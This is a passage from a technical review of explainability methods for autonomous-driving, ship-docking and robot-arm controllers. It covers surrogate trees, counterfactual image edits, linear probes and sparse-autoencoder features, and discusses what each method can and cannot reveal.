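Pixel heatmaps have a similar difficulty with planners that score candidate paths. *Discrete Diffusion for Reflective Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives a path a safety score of 1 if it causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object, and 0 for any other collision that is the car's fault. On an empty road, a path scores 1 because there is nothing to hit, so the heatmap has no obstacle pixels to highlight.

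If a network predicts this score, LRP still divides the 1 among the pixels, and it may highlight the road surface or the trees. Integrated Gradients gives scores that add up to zero if the network also predicts 1 for the baseline image. An engineer would learn little from either heatmap about why the path was safe.

Explaining a low score makes more sense. An engineer can take a path that the planner rejected and find which pixels lowered its score, or explain the difference between that path and the chosen one. Motzkus and Bernhard did something similar with internal features. In a planner called GTRS, the features representing the car ahead had only a moderate influence on the predicted collision scores of the top-rated paths, which avoided that car, but a much stronger influence on the scores of paths likely to hit it.

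## Simpler stand-in models and "what if" scenes

Heatmaps do not show whether a car would still have braked if a parked van had been a metre further away. To answer this, engineers can train a surrogate model to copy the network and use the copy to find the answer, or they can change the scene and run the network again. A changed scene that leads to a different decision is called a counterfactual.

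### Copying one decision

Ribeiro and Singh (2016) introduced LIME, the best-known local surrogate, in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many slightly altered versions of one input and runs the network on each. It then fits a weighted sum g to the results by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

where z is an altered input, f(z) is the network's output for it, and π(z) is larger the closer z is to the original. LIME also keeps the number of inputs in g small. The inputs with the largest weights form the explanation.

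The result depends on how far the altered versions range. Take a controller that brakes according to the gap d to the car ahead, in metres:

brake = max(0, (40 − d) / 40)

The real gap is 38 metres. If LIME tries gaps of 36 and 40 metres, the braking is 0.1 and 0, so it correctly estimates that each extra metre reduces braking by 0.025. If it tries gaps of 28 and 48 metres, the braking is 0.3 and 0, and the estimate falls to 0.015 because the fitted line now spans more gaps at which the brake is off. In practice, LIME draws many samples at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this random sampling as a source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

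### Copying a whole controller

A decision tree can copy the controller's behaviour in every situation. It consists of yes-or-no questions, such as "is the gap under 20 metres?". Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the action.

The obvious way to train the tree is on recordings of the network driving. But a tree trained like this has imitation learning's usual difficulty in recovering from errors. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) dealt with this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*. Their algorithm, VIPER, works in a loop:

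1. The network takes control, and VIPER records each state along with the network's action.
2. VIPER draws a training set from the records, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly, and trains a tree on it.
3. The tree takes control. VIPER records the states it reaches, labels each with the action the network would have chosen there, and returns to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the best tree. It measures how costly a wrong action would be in state s by

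V(s) − min_a Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the total future reward if the network stays in control, and Q(s, a) is the total if action a comes first and the network then takes over. The difference is small on an empty road, where most actions lead to a similar total, and large just before a collision.

To show why this weighting matters, Bastani and colleagues constructed a problem in which the copy that agrees with the expert more often is the worse one. That copy chose the expert's action in every state but one and lost the entire reward because of that single error, while another copy that disagreed with the expert almost everywhere still earned nearly the full reward.

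In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and leaves) that matched the network's perfect score. Without the weighting, the tree needed 7,967 nodes. A tree for a simulated running robot had 9,757 nodes and scored slightly lower than the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone can trace a single decision through a tree of this kind, but nobody could work out its actions unaided.

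Some behaviour is also hard to capture in a tree. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) notes that a tree performs poorly when it approximates the expert poorly. The rule "brake if the gap in metres is less than twice the speed in metres per second" is short, but a tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate it in steps, using a series of separate tests.

Trees also need named inputs. The Pong network worked from the screen image, while the tree that copied it received seven numbers, such as the ball's position and speed. A tree that copied a car's camera network would similarly need a list of objects. If the network braked because it mistook a shadow for a stopped car, the tree could not show this, since the list would have no entry for shadows.

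### A ship-docking controller

Ships offer a good test of surrogates because some of their controllers take a short list of named numbers as input. Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022) copied one such controller in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*. It was a network with two hidden layers of 400 units, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulation of Trondheim harbour to bring a vessel to its berth from up to 400 metres away.

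Its nine inputs were the forward and sideways distances to the berth, the heading error, the forward, sideways and turning speeds, the distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, and whether the vessel had touched anything. Its five outputs were the force and angle of each of the two rotating thrusters at the stern and the force of a sideways thruster at the bow.

Thruster forces vary continuously, so a tree with one fixed action per leaf would need a great many leaves. A linear model tree instead has a weighted sum of the inputs in each leaf, fitted to the network's outputs in that region. The weights also provide the explanation. The share of input i is

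I_i = w_i x_i / Σ_j |w_j x_j|

For example, a leaf might set a thruster's force in kilonewtons to 0.5 × distance − 20 × speed + 10. At 60 metres and one metre per second, the force is 30 − 20 + 10 = 20 kilonewtons. Distance gets a share of 60% and speed gets −40%, where the signs show that distance increased the thrust and speed reduced it.

This calculation leaves out the constant, so it cannot explain a leaf that contains only a constant. It also ignores the questions that led to the leaf, although one such as "is there an obstacle within ten metres?" may be the main reason for the action. An input whose value is zero always gets a share of zero, so the heading seems irrelevant when the ship is on exactly the right heading. Integrated Gradients has a similar problem with black pixels when the baseline is black.

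In a second study, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2022) improved the copy by making the tree test position and heading first, then the nearest obstacle, and finally speeds. Fixing this order cut the time to build a 50-leaf tree from 171 to 118 seconds and made the trees smaller and more accurate.

| Tree | Leaves | Average error, as a share of each output's range |
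|---|---|---|
| First study | 681 | 7.6% to 9.3% |
| Second study, questions in any order | 467 | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| Second study, fixed order | 312 | 1.3% to 2.2% |
| Second study, fixed order | 100 | 1.8% to 2.7% |

The two studies used different test runs, so the first row is only roughly comparable with the others. For the 312-leaf tree, the standard deviation of the errors was two to three times the average error, which suggests many small errors and a few large ones.

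Gjærum and colleagues designed the tree to run alongside the network in real time. They did not report how long an explanation takes, but the 312-leaf tree makes at most 12 checks and then about 40 multiplications, compared with about 166,000 multiplications in the network.

Both studies also tested the trees by letting them steer. In the first study, the tree hit something about 3% more often than the network did. The two usually followed similar paths, and differed most in runs where the network failed. In the second study, the network completed a difficult docking that began with the vessel reversing, but the 467-leaf tree hit the edge of the harbour. A tree can have a small average error in each thruster command and still produce a different outcome, because errors in several thrusters can add up.

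The second study proposed separate displays for developers and ship's officers. Developers would see plots of every input's share over time. An officer would see the forces drawn on a picture of the vessel, with the shares combined into four: distance to the berth, speed, obstacle and heading. An officer could misread the display, because a high share for speed means speed affected the action, not that the ship is going fast. Gjærum and colleagues did not test the displays on officers. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf note a general lack of such tests for autonomous ships in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*.

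### When 98% agreement is not enough

Fidelity is the share of states in which a surrogate makes the same choice as the network. For example, a decision tree might agree with a car's network in 9,800 of 10,000 states, a fidelity of 98%. If 250 of the 10,000 states are near-collisions, and 150 of the 200 disagreements occur there, the tree's fidelity in near-collisions is only 40%.

| States | Number | Disagreements | Fidelity |
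|---|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions | 250 | 150 | 40% |
| All others | 9,750 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

The tree explains very well why the car does nothing unusual on an ordinary road, but in a near-collision it is wrong more often than right. A spot check of 100 random states would probably miss this, because only two or three of them would be near-collisions.

Weighting the states as VIPER does would expose the problem. If each near-collision counted as much as 100 ordinary states, fidelity would fall from 98% to 57%. But the engineer has to choose the weights, and a network trained only by imitation has no reward from which to calculate them.

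A surrogate can also learn a shortcut of its own. In the earlier red-light example, a tree that checks only for stopped cars would agree in 95% of the frames with a network that correctly responds to the light. An engineer reading the tree would wrongly conclude that the network ignores traffic lights. Changing the light in a few frames would correct that mistake.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

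Finding a counterfactual is a constrained minimisation:

minimise D(x, x′), subject to M(x′) = y and x′ being a realistic scene

where x is the original scene, x′ the changed one, D the size of the change, M the network's decision and y a decision other than the original one. For a planner that outputs a path, the engineer first has to turn the path into a decision, such as whether the planned speed drops below walking pace.

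A car that brakes whenever the gap in metres is less than twice its speed in metres per second will brake at 15 metres per second with a gap of 25 metres. It would have carried on with a gap of 30 metres, or at a speed of 12.5 metres per second. The change in speed is smaller if D counts one metre per second as one metre, but the change in gap is smaller if D counts it as five metres, so the engineer's choice of D partly determines the explanation.

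Counterfactuals handle redundant causes better than hiding one object at a time. In the earlier example with a pedestrian and brake lights, the smallest change that makes the controller release the brake is to remove both.

A "what if" scene has to be realistic because altering many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice can often flip a network's decision. An image altered this way, called an adversarial example, reveals a weakness in the network but does not show an engineer how the network responds to pedestrians or traffic lights.

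*CounterScene* (2026) uses "counterfactual" for a different problem, which is finding the smallest change in one road user's behaviour that makes a safe scene dangerous. This is useful for creating tests and explains what kept the scene safe, but it doesn't explain what the network responded to.

### Making realistic changes with image generators

An image generator G turns a fairly short list of numbers z, called a code, into a picture. Searching through codes instead of pixels keeps the results close to pictures of the kind the generator learned from. The problem becomes

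minimise L(M(G(z)), y) + λ × D(z, z₀)

where z₀ is the code of the original image. L is large when the network's decision is far from y, and λ sets how strongly the search avoids large changes. Backpropagation through both the network and the generator shows how to adjust z, while the weights of both stay fixed.

Jacob, Zablocki and colleagues applied this to driving in *STEEX*. Their method labels every pixel as car, road, traffic light and so on, and gives each class its own code. This lets it change the appearance of a class while keeping the layout of the scene fixed. In tests on a network that decides from a single image whether a car can move forward, the method flipped more than 99.5% of decisions.

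In one scene, the car had stopped at a red light behind another stopped car. The first counterfactual turned the light green and switched off the other car's brake lights, so it was unclear whether both changes mattered. When Jacob and colleagues allowed only the traffic light to change, the network decided to move forward, even though the stopped car was still in the way. In other scenes, green or red gleams on buildings were enough to change the decision. Both are specific faults that an engineer could investigate.

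*OCTET* (Zemni, Chen and colleagues, 2022) can also move objects. Its generator builds a scene from 40 "blobs", each with a position, size, shape and style, and learns without labels which blobs should represent cars or stretches of road. D adds up the absolute changes to all these numbers, which favours changing only a few blobs. An engineer can also restrict the search to one blob, for example to find how much closer the car ahead would have to be for the decision to change.

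Zemni and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals helped people understand a network's decisions. They trained a network to decide whether a car could turn right, but deliberately gave it a flaw that made cars on the left also affect the decision. Forty volunteers familiar with deep learning studied 16 images and the network's decisions, and half of them also saw counterfactuals. All of them then predicted its decisions on 12 new images. The group that had seen counterfactuals was right 70% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the other group. When asked to describe the network's behaviour, 65% of the first group mentioned the left side, while nobody in the second group did.

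The network was wrong on half of the images, so volunteers could not score well just by knowing how to drive. This avoids the problem that Poché and colleagues found in similar tests. But the flaw involved the positions of cars, which OCTET is designed to change. The study provides no evidence that people would find a flaw that no edit to the image can reveal, such as one involving the car's own speed.

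*SAFE* (2023) objects that *STEEX* and *OCTET* let users select what to change, so the result may be far from the point where the decision flips. *SAFE* instead uses a heatmap to choose the region, and in one example it fades out the car ahead until "stop" becomes "go". But removing a whole car is also a large change, and the example doesn't show whether moving the car back five metres would have been enough to change the decision.

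More recent work often uses general-purpose image editors that follow written instructions. *SparseWAM* (2026) used one to remove the vehicle ahead, insert a pedestrian, or change the scene to night or rain, with 400 pairs of original and edited images for each change. These edits are simpler than counterfactuals because the engineer picks a change and measures its effect, rather than searching for the smallest change that flips a decision.

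### Edits that mislead

If an edit removes a pedestrian but also brightens the road, and the car then drives on, the engineer can't tell which change made the difference. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* identifies such entangled changes as a common fault of methods that edit raw pixels or a single code for the whole image. Its method represents objects separately so that it can change one and preserve the rest. In *Making Heads or Tails*, Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues swap in regions from real photographs instead of generating new content, and require each region to show the same kind of part as the one it replaces.

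Passing an image through a generator can change the network's decision even if nothing is deliberately edited. When Zemni and colleagues reconstructed images this way, the network made the same decision on 91.3% of them, and reconstruction errors flipped the rest. That share fell to 73.0% when the reconstruction did not specifically preserve the features the network used. An engineer should therefore compare the edited image with its unedited reconstruction as well as with the original photograph.

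*SparseWAM* lists other failures, such as leaving the removed object partly visible or altering the road layout. Two people checked every edited image and rejected 1.82% of the edits. This low rate is reassuring, but a network may still respond to traces of editing that people can't see.

An edit can also leave too much unchanged. When Manalu and colleagues erased the object a driving model had cited, they kept the record of the car's recent motion. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), which uses image edits to test learned features, does the same. If the car had already begun to slow for a lorry, the edited input combines an empty road with a record of the car slowing down. A network that tends to repeat its previous action may keep braking, and the engineer might wrongly conclude that the lorry had no effect.

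### What each method gives a supervisor and an engineer

A ship's officer can use a surrogate while the vessel is moving, because a small tree produces its output almost immediately. OCTET is far too slow for a safety driver, taking about 28 seconds per image, mostly for reconstruction. Supervisors could still study counterfactuals during their training to learn how a controller tends to behave, much as the volunteers did.

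Gjærum and colleagues also suggest alerting a supervisor when the tree and the network disagree, since their paths diverged most when the network was failing. In the fidelity example, 150 of the 200 alerts would come during near-collisions, a respectable rate for a warning system, but the other 100 near-collisions would trigger no alert. The supervisor also would not know from an alert whether the network or the tree was wrong.

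A surrogate gives engineers an overview of the controller, while counterfactuals give them specific test cases. A surrogate decision tree can show that a ship's controller follows different rules near the quay and in open water, which no single edited image could show. An edited image in which a gleam on a building makes the car set off is easier to act on, because engineers can add similar images to the training data and check whether the fault disappears. Counterfactuals also suit accident investigators, who have one particular scene to explain.

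A tree can supply counterfactuals too. For their 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues calculated the distance to the nearest state with a different action in under three seconds per state. For a neural network with the same seven inputs, a specialised verification program took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree's answers are exact for the tree itself, but may not hold for the network it stands in for.

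### Whether a surrogate explains only itself

The main objection to surrogates is that an engineer who studies one learns about the surrogate and not the network. For example, Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree with only 31 nodes from a network that played a simplified version of Pong, and the tree played perfectly in every test run. A verification program then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree could swing the paddle back and forth and miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have wrongly reported that it did.

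They repaired the tree by adding one question, and then proved that it never loses. The proof doesn't cover the network, which could have other faults that nobody has found. This no longer matters if the tree replaces the network, because the tree is then both the explanation and the controller. Gjærum and colleagues suggest this for docking, but their trees did not yet steer as well as the network.

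When the network stays in control, engineers can test a surrogate's predictions on it. If a tree brakes for gaps under 20 metres, they can run the network with gaps of 19 and 21 metres, keeping everything else the same. If the network brakes only at 19 metres, they have learned something about the network itself. In the near-collisions of the fidelity example, this test would often show that the tree was wrong. The objection is therefore decisive against a surrogate that nobody has checked in the situations that matter, but much weaker against one whose predictions prove correct there.

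Counterfactuals run the network itself, so they avoid the objection to stand-in models, although a badly edited scene can still give the wrong answer. Both methods show only how outputs depend on inputs, so neither can distinguish a controller that brakes because it detects a cone from one that brakes because it misclassifies the cone as a stopped car.

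## Reading a driving network's internal activations

Engineers have to look at the activations between a controller's input and output to tell whether it has mistaken a cone for a stopped car. The two main tools for reading these activations are probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe tests for one piece of information that the engineer chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activations down into a list of features, which the engineer then has to identify. Both methods can also supply the directions in activation space needed to change a feature and test its effect on the planned path.

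### Probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of a finished network. For each possible answer l, it calculates

score_l = w_l · h + b_l

where h holds the layer's activations, and the weights w_l and the constant b_l belong to the probe. The probe's prediction is the answer with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe and leaves the driving network as it is. To look for "stopped car ahead", an engineer needs a set of frames with labels saying whether there was one.

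If the probe is accurate on new frames, the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The probe has to be simple because a large network trained on the same activations might compute the answer itself. However, a linear probe can fail either because the information is missing or because extracting it requires a more complicated calculation.

An accurate probe also doesn't prove that the planner uses the information the probe reads. Suppose one unit in a layer holds the speed of the car ahead, another holds its colour, and the brake command depends only on the speed. A probe for colour would be right every time, even though changing the colour would never affect the braking.

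*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that most probes of models that act in the world test for something that is true now, such as a gap of 20 metres to the car ahead. Planning also requires predicting that the gap will shrink to five metres if the car keeps its speed and to 15 if it brakes. A probe for the current gap can be perfectly accurate even if the network represents neither outcome.

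### Predicting where other vehicles will go

Jeon and colleagues trained probes to decode where vehicles would be one, two, three and four seconds later. They divided the area within 50 metres of the car into a grid of 64 cells, each 12.5 metres across, and the probe had to pick the right cell. They tested two planners, one trained by imitation and the other by reinforcement learning, each with a little over a million parameters. They also tested a traffic-forecasting model called SMART. The planners received lists of vehicles and road points instead of camera images.

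Those lists already contain every vehicle's position and speed, so a probe could do fairly well without the network's processing. Jeon and colleagues therefore trained a second set of probes directly on the input. Only the difference in performance between the two sets can be credited to what the network learned.

In the imitation planner, the probes decoded the car's own future position far better than the positions of other vehicles. Their F1 score, which combines how often a predicted cell was right with how many of the vehicles in that cell the probe found, was more than 50% for the car itself and less than 10% for other vehicles. High scores are hard to reach because they are averaged over cells, so a cell that vehicles rarely enter counts as much as a busy one. But the network's activations also improved more on the input probes for the car's own position. With the most training data,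 the gain one second ahead was 17 percentage points for the car itself and only six for other vehicles. At four seconds, the gains were 18 points and less than two.

The planner trained by reinforcement learning collided with other vehicles less often (2.3% against 7.3%). But when predicting other vehicles four seconds into the future, probes on its activations did slightly worse than probes on its input. A planner can evidently drive better while keeping less information about distant events, so a probe's score doesn't measure how well a network drives.

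### The last second before a collision

Jeon and colleagues also used the probes to study simulated collisions. For each grid cell, they calculated (w − a)/a, where w is the probability the probe gave the cell shortly before impact and a is the average probability over whole drives. If the planner had detected the danger early, the cells around the other vehicle would have stood out several seconds before the collision.

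In the imitation planner, the signal stayed weak and spread out until the last ten steps (one second), when it concentrated close to the car. That is usually too late, because a car travelling at 15 metres per second needs almost two seconds to stop, even when braking hard at eight metres per second squared. The other planner showed a similar pattern, but it had so few collisions that many cells had too little data.

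Jeon and colleagues did not show that the late signal caused the crashes, because they compared the moments before a crash with ordinary driving, not with close calls. If the signal comes just as late in close calls, some other factor must determine which encounters end in a collision. The cells are also so coarse, at 12.5 metres across, that one can contain both a car passing safely in the next lane and a car about to hit.

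The probes partly explain why these planners drive worse when researchers delete the surrounding traffic. Without other vehicles, the planners left the road more often, though less so after training on more data. In one scene without traffic, the car crashed after about four seconds, and from then on its decoded plan no longer led to the goal. With traffic present, the car also crashed, about two seconds later, but its decoded plan still led to the goal afterwards. Jeon and colleagues suspect that the planner loses its way on empty roads because its training data contained hardly any.

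### Correcting a prediction inside the network

To find out whether a planner uses its predictions about other vehicles, Jeon and colleagues changed those predictions. Each vehicle has its own activations g in an early layer. To make the network "expect" a vehicle in cell l, they added the probe's own weights for that cell:

g′ = g + (α / |S|) × Σ_s w_l^s

Here s ranges over the set S of future times, w_l^s is the probe's weight vector for cell l at time s, and α sets the strength of the change. The researchers then ran the remaining layers and used another probe in a later layer to decode the car's own plan.

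In some scenes, researchers moved another vehicle's predicted position into the car's path to see whether the plan would avoid it. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one to see whether the plan improved.

| Model | Plan responded to an invented conflict | Plan improved after a correction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation planner | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 |
| Reinforcement-learning planner | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 |
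| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 |

The plan changed in about six out of ten cases for every model. This is better evidence than an accurate probe alone, because a change to another vehicle altered the car's own plan. The imitation planner changed its route in 20 of the 23 cases that called for it, but sped up in only four of 15. Even when Jeon and colleagues moved the predicted positions of the vehicles in front further ahead, its plan often stayed in the same cell.

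However, a probe decoded the altered plans from a later layer, and no car drove them. The counts also lack a baseline, although Jeon and colleagues moved vehicles to random cells in a few illustrated scenes. There, the plan sometimes stayed the same and sometimes became a zigzag, so at least part of the response may come from any disturbance of the activations.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can only detect what an engineer thought to look for, so it would miss a shortcut that nobody suspects. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a learned list, called a dictionary. Each feature has a direction in the layer. The dictionary is normally larger than the layer because superposition lets a layer store more features than it has units.

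The autoencoder has two steps:

z = max(0, TopK(W_enc x))

x̂ = W_dec z

The encoder weights W_enc turn the activations into one number per feature. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero, which makes the code z sparse. The decoder weights W_dec add up the directions of the active features to rebuild the activations. Training minimises the reconstruction loss ‖x − x̂‖², the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt activations. Some versions replace TopK with a penalty on the size of the code, as in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), where a larger penalty leaves fewer features active at once.

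In the earlier two-unit layer, the directions were (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (−0.5, 0.87) for a stop sign and (−0.5, −0.87) for a wet road. Suppose an autoencoder has learned these three directions, uses them for both encoding and decoding, and has k = 2. A scene with only a stop sign gives the code (0, 1, 0), and the decoder rebuilds (−0.5, 0.87) exactly. A scene with a pedestrian and a stop sign gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), which has the right two features but at half their strength. The decoder therefore rebuilds (0.25, 0.43) instead of (0.5, 0.87), a loss of about 0.25.

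Training rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features, so the learned directions may not match the ones the network uses or mean anything to a person.

Driving researchers have so far used small dictionaries. Motzkus and Bernhard chose 256 features, no more than the number of units in the layer, with k = 64. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) used 384 features for a layer of 384 units, with k = 24. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) made the same choice for models that control robot arms in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*. In their tests, larger dictionaries had far more dead features, which never activate, and were about as easy to interpret.

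Motzkus and Bernhard also kept the dictionary small because driving datasets contain many frames from the same few places, so a large dictionary can devote features to particular recordings. A larger dictionary also spread simple information across more features. With 256 features, the best single match for the car's speed, acceleration or route command had an average correlation of 0.85. With 1,024 features and k = 128, this fell to 0.76. These reasons are sensible, but a dictionary no larger than the layer cannot list every feature if the layer stores more features than it has units.

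### From a car ahead to a traffic-light score

Motzkus and Bernhard inserted their autoencoder into GTRS just before the part that scores its candidate paths. GTRS predicts separate scores for progress, collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and so on. This makes it possible to trace which features affect which score, a method called circuit analysis. For a feature i and a score f, it works as follows:

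1. Estimate the feature's effect from the gradient, as ∂f/∂z_i × (z_i − z̄_i), where z̄_i is the feature's average value. This is fast enough to do for every feature.
2. For the most promising features, set z_i to z̄_i, rerun the rest of the planner and measure how much f really changes.
3. Keep the connections whose effect exceeds a chosen fraction of the strongest effect on the same score.

To name features, the researchers looked at the scenes that activated each one most strongly, grouped features that were active together, and used relevance propagation to draw a heatmap for each feature. Several features responded to a car ahead, but differed in how they responded to its distance, type and colour. Another seemed to represent yellow markings at left turns. In one scene it was strongly active but lowered the score of the straight-ahead path, so a feature's activity alone would not have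 reliably shown its effect.

The "car ahead" features affected every score, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard single out feature 58 and suggest that the planner learned a correlation, since a car close in front often means a queue at a junction. If so, this is a real case similar to the earlier red-light example, in which a network stops for stopped cars instead of the light.

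The circuit supports this reading only weakly. It records how much the "car ahead" feature affected the traffic-light score, but not whether the effect was to raise or lower the score. The cut-off in step 3 is relative, so a connection can survive even if no feature has much effect on that score. People named feature 58 "car ahead" after looking at the scenes that activated it most. If it actually represents "queue at a junction", it is reasonable for the network to use it to judge compliance with traffic lights.

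They could test this by editing images to show a car ahead on an open road with no junction. If feature 58 stayed inactive, they would have to rename it.

Motzkus and Bernhard's finding that the iPad planner ignores its rear camera is easier to trust, because it did not depend on naming any feature. They suggest either removing the camera or forcing the planner to use it during training.

### Switching off three features

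Feature 177 in GTRS negatively influenced several scores, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. Motzkus and Bernhard set all three to zero in every scene and tested the planner on NAVSIM with an extended version of the benchmark's driving score, which runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall driving score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
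| Keeping to the right direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| Keeping enough time to avoid a collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The planner became more cautious, making about a sixth less progress but leaving the road much less often. It also scored higher than the original GTRS, which scored 0.524 without an autoencoder. This could save an engineer weeks of work on new data and retraining.

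It is less clear how much of the gain came from understanding the planner. Inserting the autoencoder had already lowered the score from 0.524 to about 0.496, even though it reproduced 99.5% of the variance in the activations. When Motzkus and Bernhard inserted an autoencoder with 1,024 features without switching any of them off, the score rose to 0.552, higher than the original planner's. Small, untargeted changes to this layer can therefore shift the score by about 0.03 in either direction.

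Motzkus and Bernhard do not report the obvious control, which would be to switch off three random features many times and see how often the score rises as much. They also don't say what the three features they switched off represent. An engineer who installed this fix would have a safer planner on this benchmark but would not know what had been wrong with it.

### Features that follow the route

Gagvani and colleagues built their own planner so that its internal information would be easy to find. Its view of the road comes from one front camera. The planner encodes the car's recent motion and a route command (left, right or straight on) in a single list of 384 numbers, then adds information from the image to that list in four stages. It uses the final list to propose and score 50 paths.

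They trained an autoencoder on that list and looked for features that tended to be active in the same scenes. Without using labels, they found four groups, which they matched to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. Assigning each scene to its most active group recovered the route command with 98.3% accuracy.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the route command is one of the planner's inputs and enters through the same list that the autoencoder was trained on. It would be surprising if the features did not reflect it. Most of the driving was also straight. The accuracy was 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns, which implies that between 78% and 89% of the scenes were straight, so always answering "straight" would have been right that often. The groups show that the autoencoder organises information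 in a way people can recognise, but they don't reveal anything about the planner that its designers had not put there.

Gagvani and colleagues checked how much the features depended on the camera. They ran 9,000 images through the planner with each combination of three route commands and two motion histories, one for a stopped car and one for a car cruising at about six metres per second. They then divided up the variation in the features:

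| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Route command, recent motion and their combination | 67.0% |
| Image alone | 14.3% |
| Image in combination with the other inputs | 18.5% |

Two-thirds of the variation in the planner's features was unrelated to the image. The test paired many images with unsuitable commands and speeds, so the proportions could differ on a real road. Still, a planner whose features depend mostly on speed and commands is consistent with what Li and colleagues found when they blanked VAD's cameras.

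### Do the features do what their names suggest?

To test individual features, Gagvani and colleagues used an image editor to turn green lights red or to add stop signs and pedestrians, and recorded which features changed. In one scene, a red light changed a few features sharply and the planned path came to a stop. A feature that becomes more active when a light turns red should cause braking when it is raised, so they also raised each feature that had changed by hand in unedited scenes and measured whether the planned path braked more.

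The two effects had the same sign in 61% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Their correlation was 0.17, so the response to an edit accounted for only about 3% of the variance in braking. An engineer who picked a feature because it responded to red lights would often find that it had little effect on the brakes or released them.

Some features had much more reliable effects. Raising feature 137 increased braking in all 64 test scenes. But this feature belongs to the group for fast straight driving, whose most typical scenes involve less braking than average, so someone who named it after its group would expect it to reduce braking.

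The team also could not reliably predict a feature's effect from when it was naturally active. Features that tended to be active when the path moved left or right usually moved it the same way when the team raised their activation. For the path's curvature, the direction matched in only 40% of features, which is worse than guessing.

Gagvani and colleagues also trained a small extra network to correct the planner's scores for its 50 candidate paths. With the autoencoder's features as input, this reduced the average error of the chosen path by 3.44%, or about five centimetres on an error of 1.40 metres. Using the raw activations instead reduced it by 2.74%, and using an encoder of the same size trained from scratch on the task reduced it by 2.86%. The features contain useful information in a convenient form, but most of it was available without them, since the autoencoder itself accounted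 for only around one centimetre of the improvement.

All of this was open-loop, so nobody knows whether raising feature 137 would stop a moving car smoothly, late or at all.

### Steering forecasts and robot arms

Changing a network's activations has far more predictable effects in some related models. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) studied networks that forecast how road users will move. They found the main direction in which activations differed between fast and slow road users. Adding this direction to the activations raised the forecast speed, and subtracting it lowered the speed. Within a range of 50% either way, the change in speed was almost exactly proportional to the amount added, with a correlation of 0.988. Refining the direction with a sparse autoencoder raised the correlation to 0.993.

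In their most practical test, Taş and Wagner slowed recorded traffic to about half its real speed. The forecasts then missed by 3.27 metres on average. Subtracting enough "speed" to halve the forecasts cut the error to 1.17 metres. They knew how large the correction had to be, but corrections that were too small or too large also helped.

Speed is an easy feature to target because it is one of the model's inputs and directly affects how far a road user will travel. But the speed direction lay only 11 degrees from the direction that leads from "pedestrian" to "vehicle", whereas two unrelated directions in a layer this wide would be close to 90 degrees apart. The overlap makes sense because vehicles move faster than pedestrians, but it means that turning up the speed would also make the network's representation of a pedestrian more like that of a vehicle. The autoencoder narrowed the angle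 to eight degrees instead of separating the two directions.

Probe accuracy gave some indication of how well steering would work. The speed direction gave precise control on a dataset where a probe identified speed classes with 94.5% accuracy, but the response was much less regular on another dataset, where the probe's accuracy was 75.3%.

Experiments on robot arms provide the closed-loop evidence that driving research lacks. Swann and colleagues increased the activation of single features in a model that controls a simulated arm and let the arm act on the model's output. When they increased a feature that is normally active while the gripper is lined up above an object, the arm moved to the object and hovered there without picking it up. When they increased one that is normally active while the arm carries something to its destination, the arm skipped the object and went straight to the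 destination, where in one case it pushed a basket out of the way. Each feature had the expected effect in all three tasks tested. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* reports a related method, based on directions for speed and movement, that also worked on a physical arm.

These successes came from a small minority of features. Swann and colleagues judged 95 of 120 randomly chosen features to be interpretable, but their automatic classifier found that most features were tied to particular training episodes. The share was more than 97% in models trained on a narrow set of tasks and about 89% in a model trained on more varied data. The driving equivalent would be a feature for one junction in Pittsburgh. An engineer could easily interpret it but would learn almost nothing from it about how the car handles junctions in general. The percentages are rough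 because the classifier learned from only 30 hand-labelled features.

Swann and colleagues also found many features with a clear meaning but little or no predictable effect on the arm. For the car that brakes because it detects a stopped car in a shadow, an engineer might find a "stopped car" feature that activates at the right moment. Before attributing the braking to that feature, the engineer would still need to turn it off, rerun the planner and see the brake release, then check that turning off other features of the same strength does not release it.

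## Planners that must decide through named concepts

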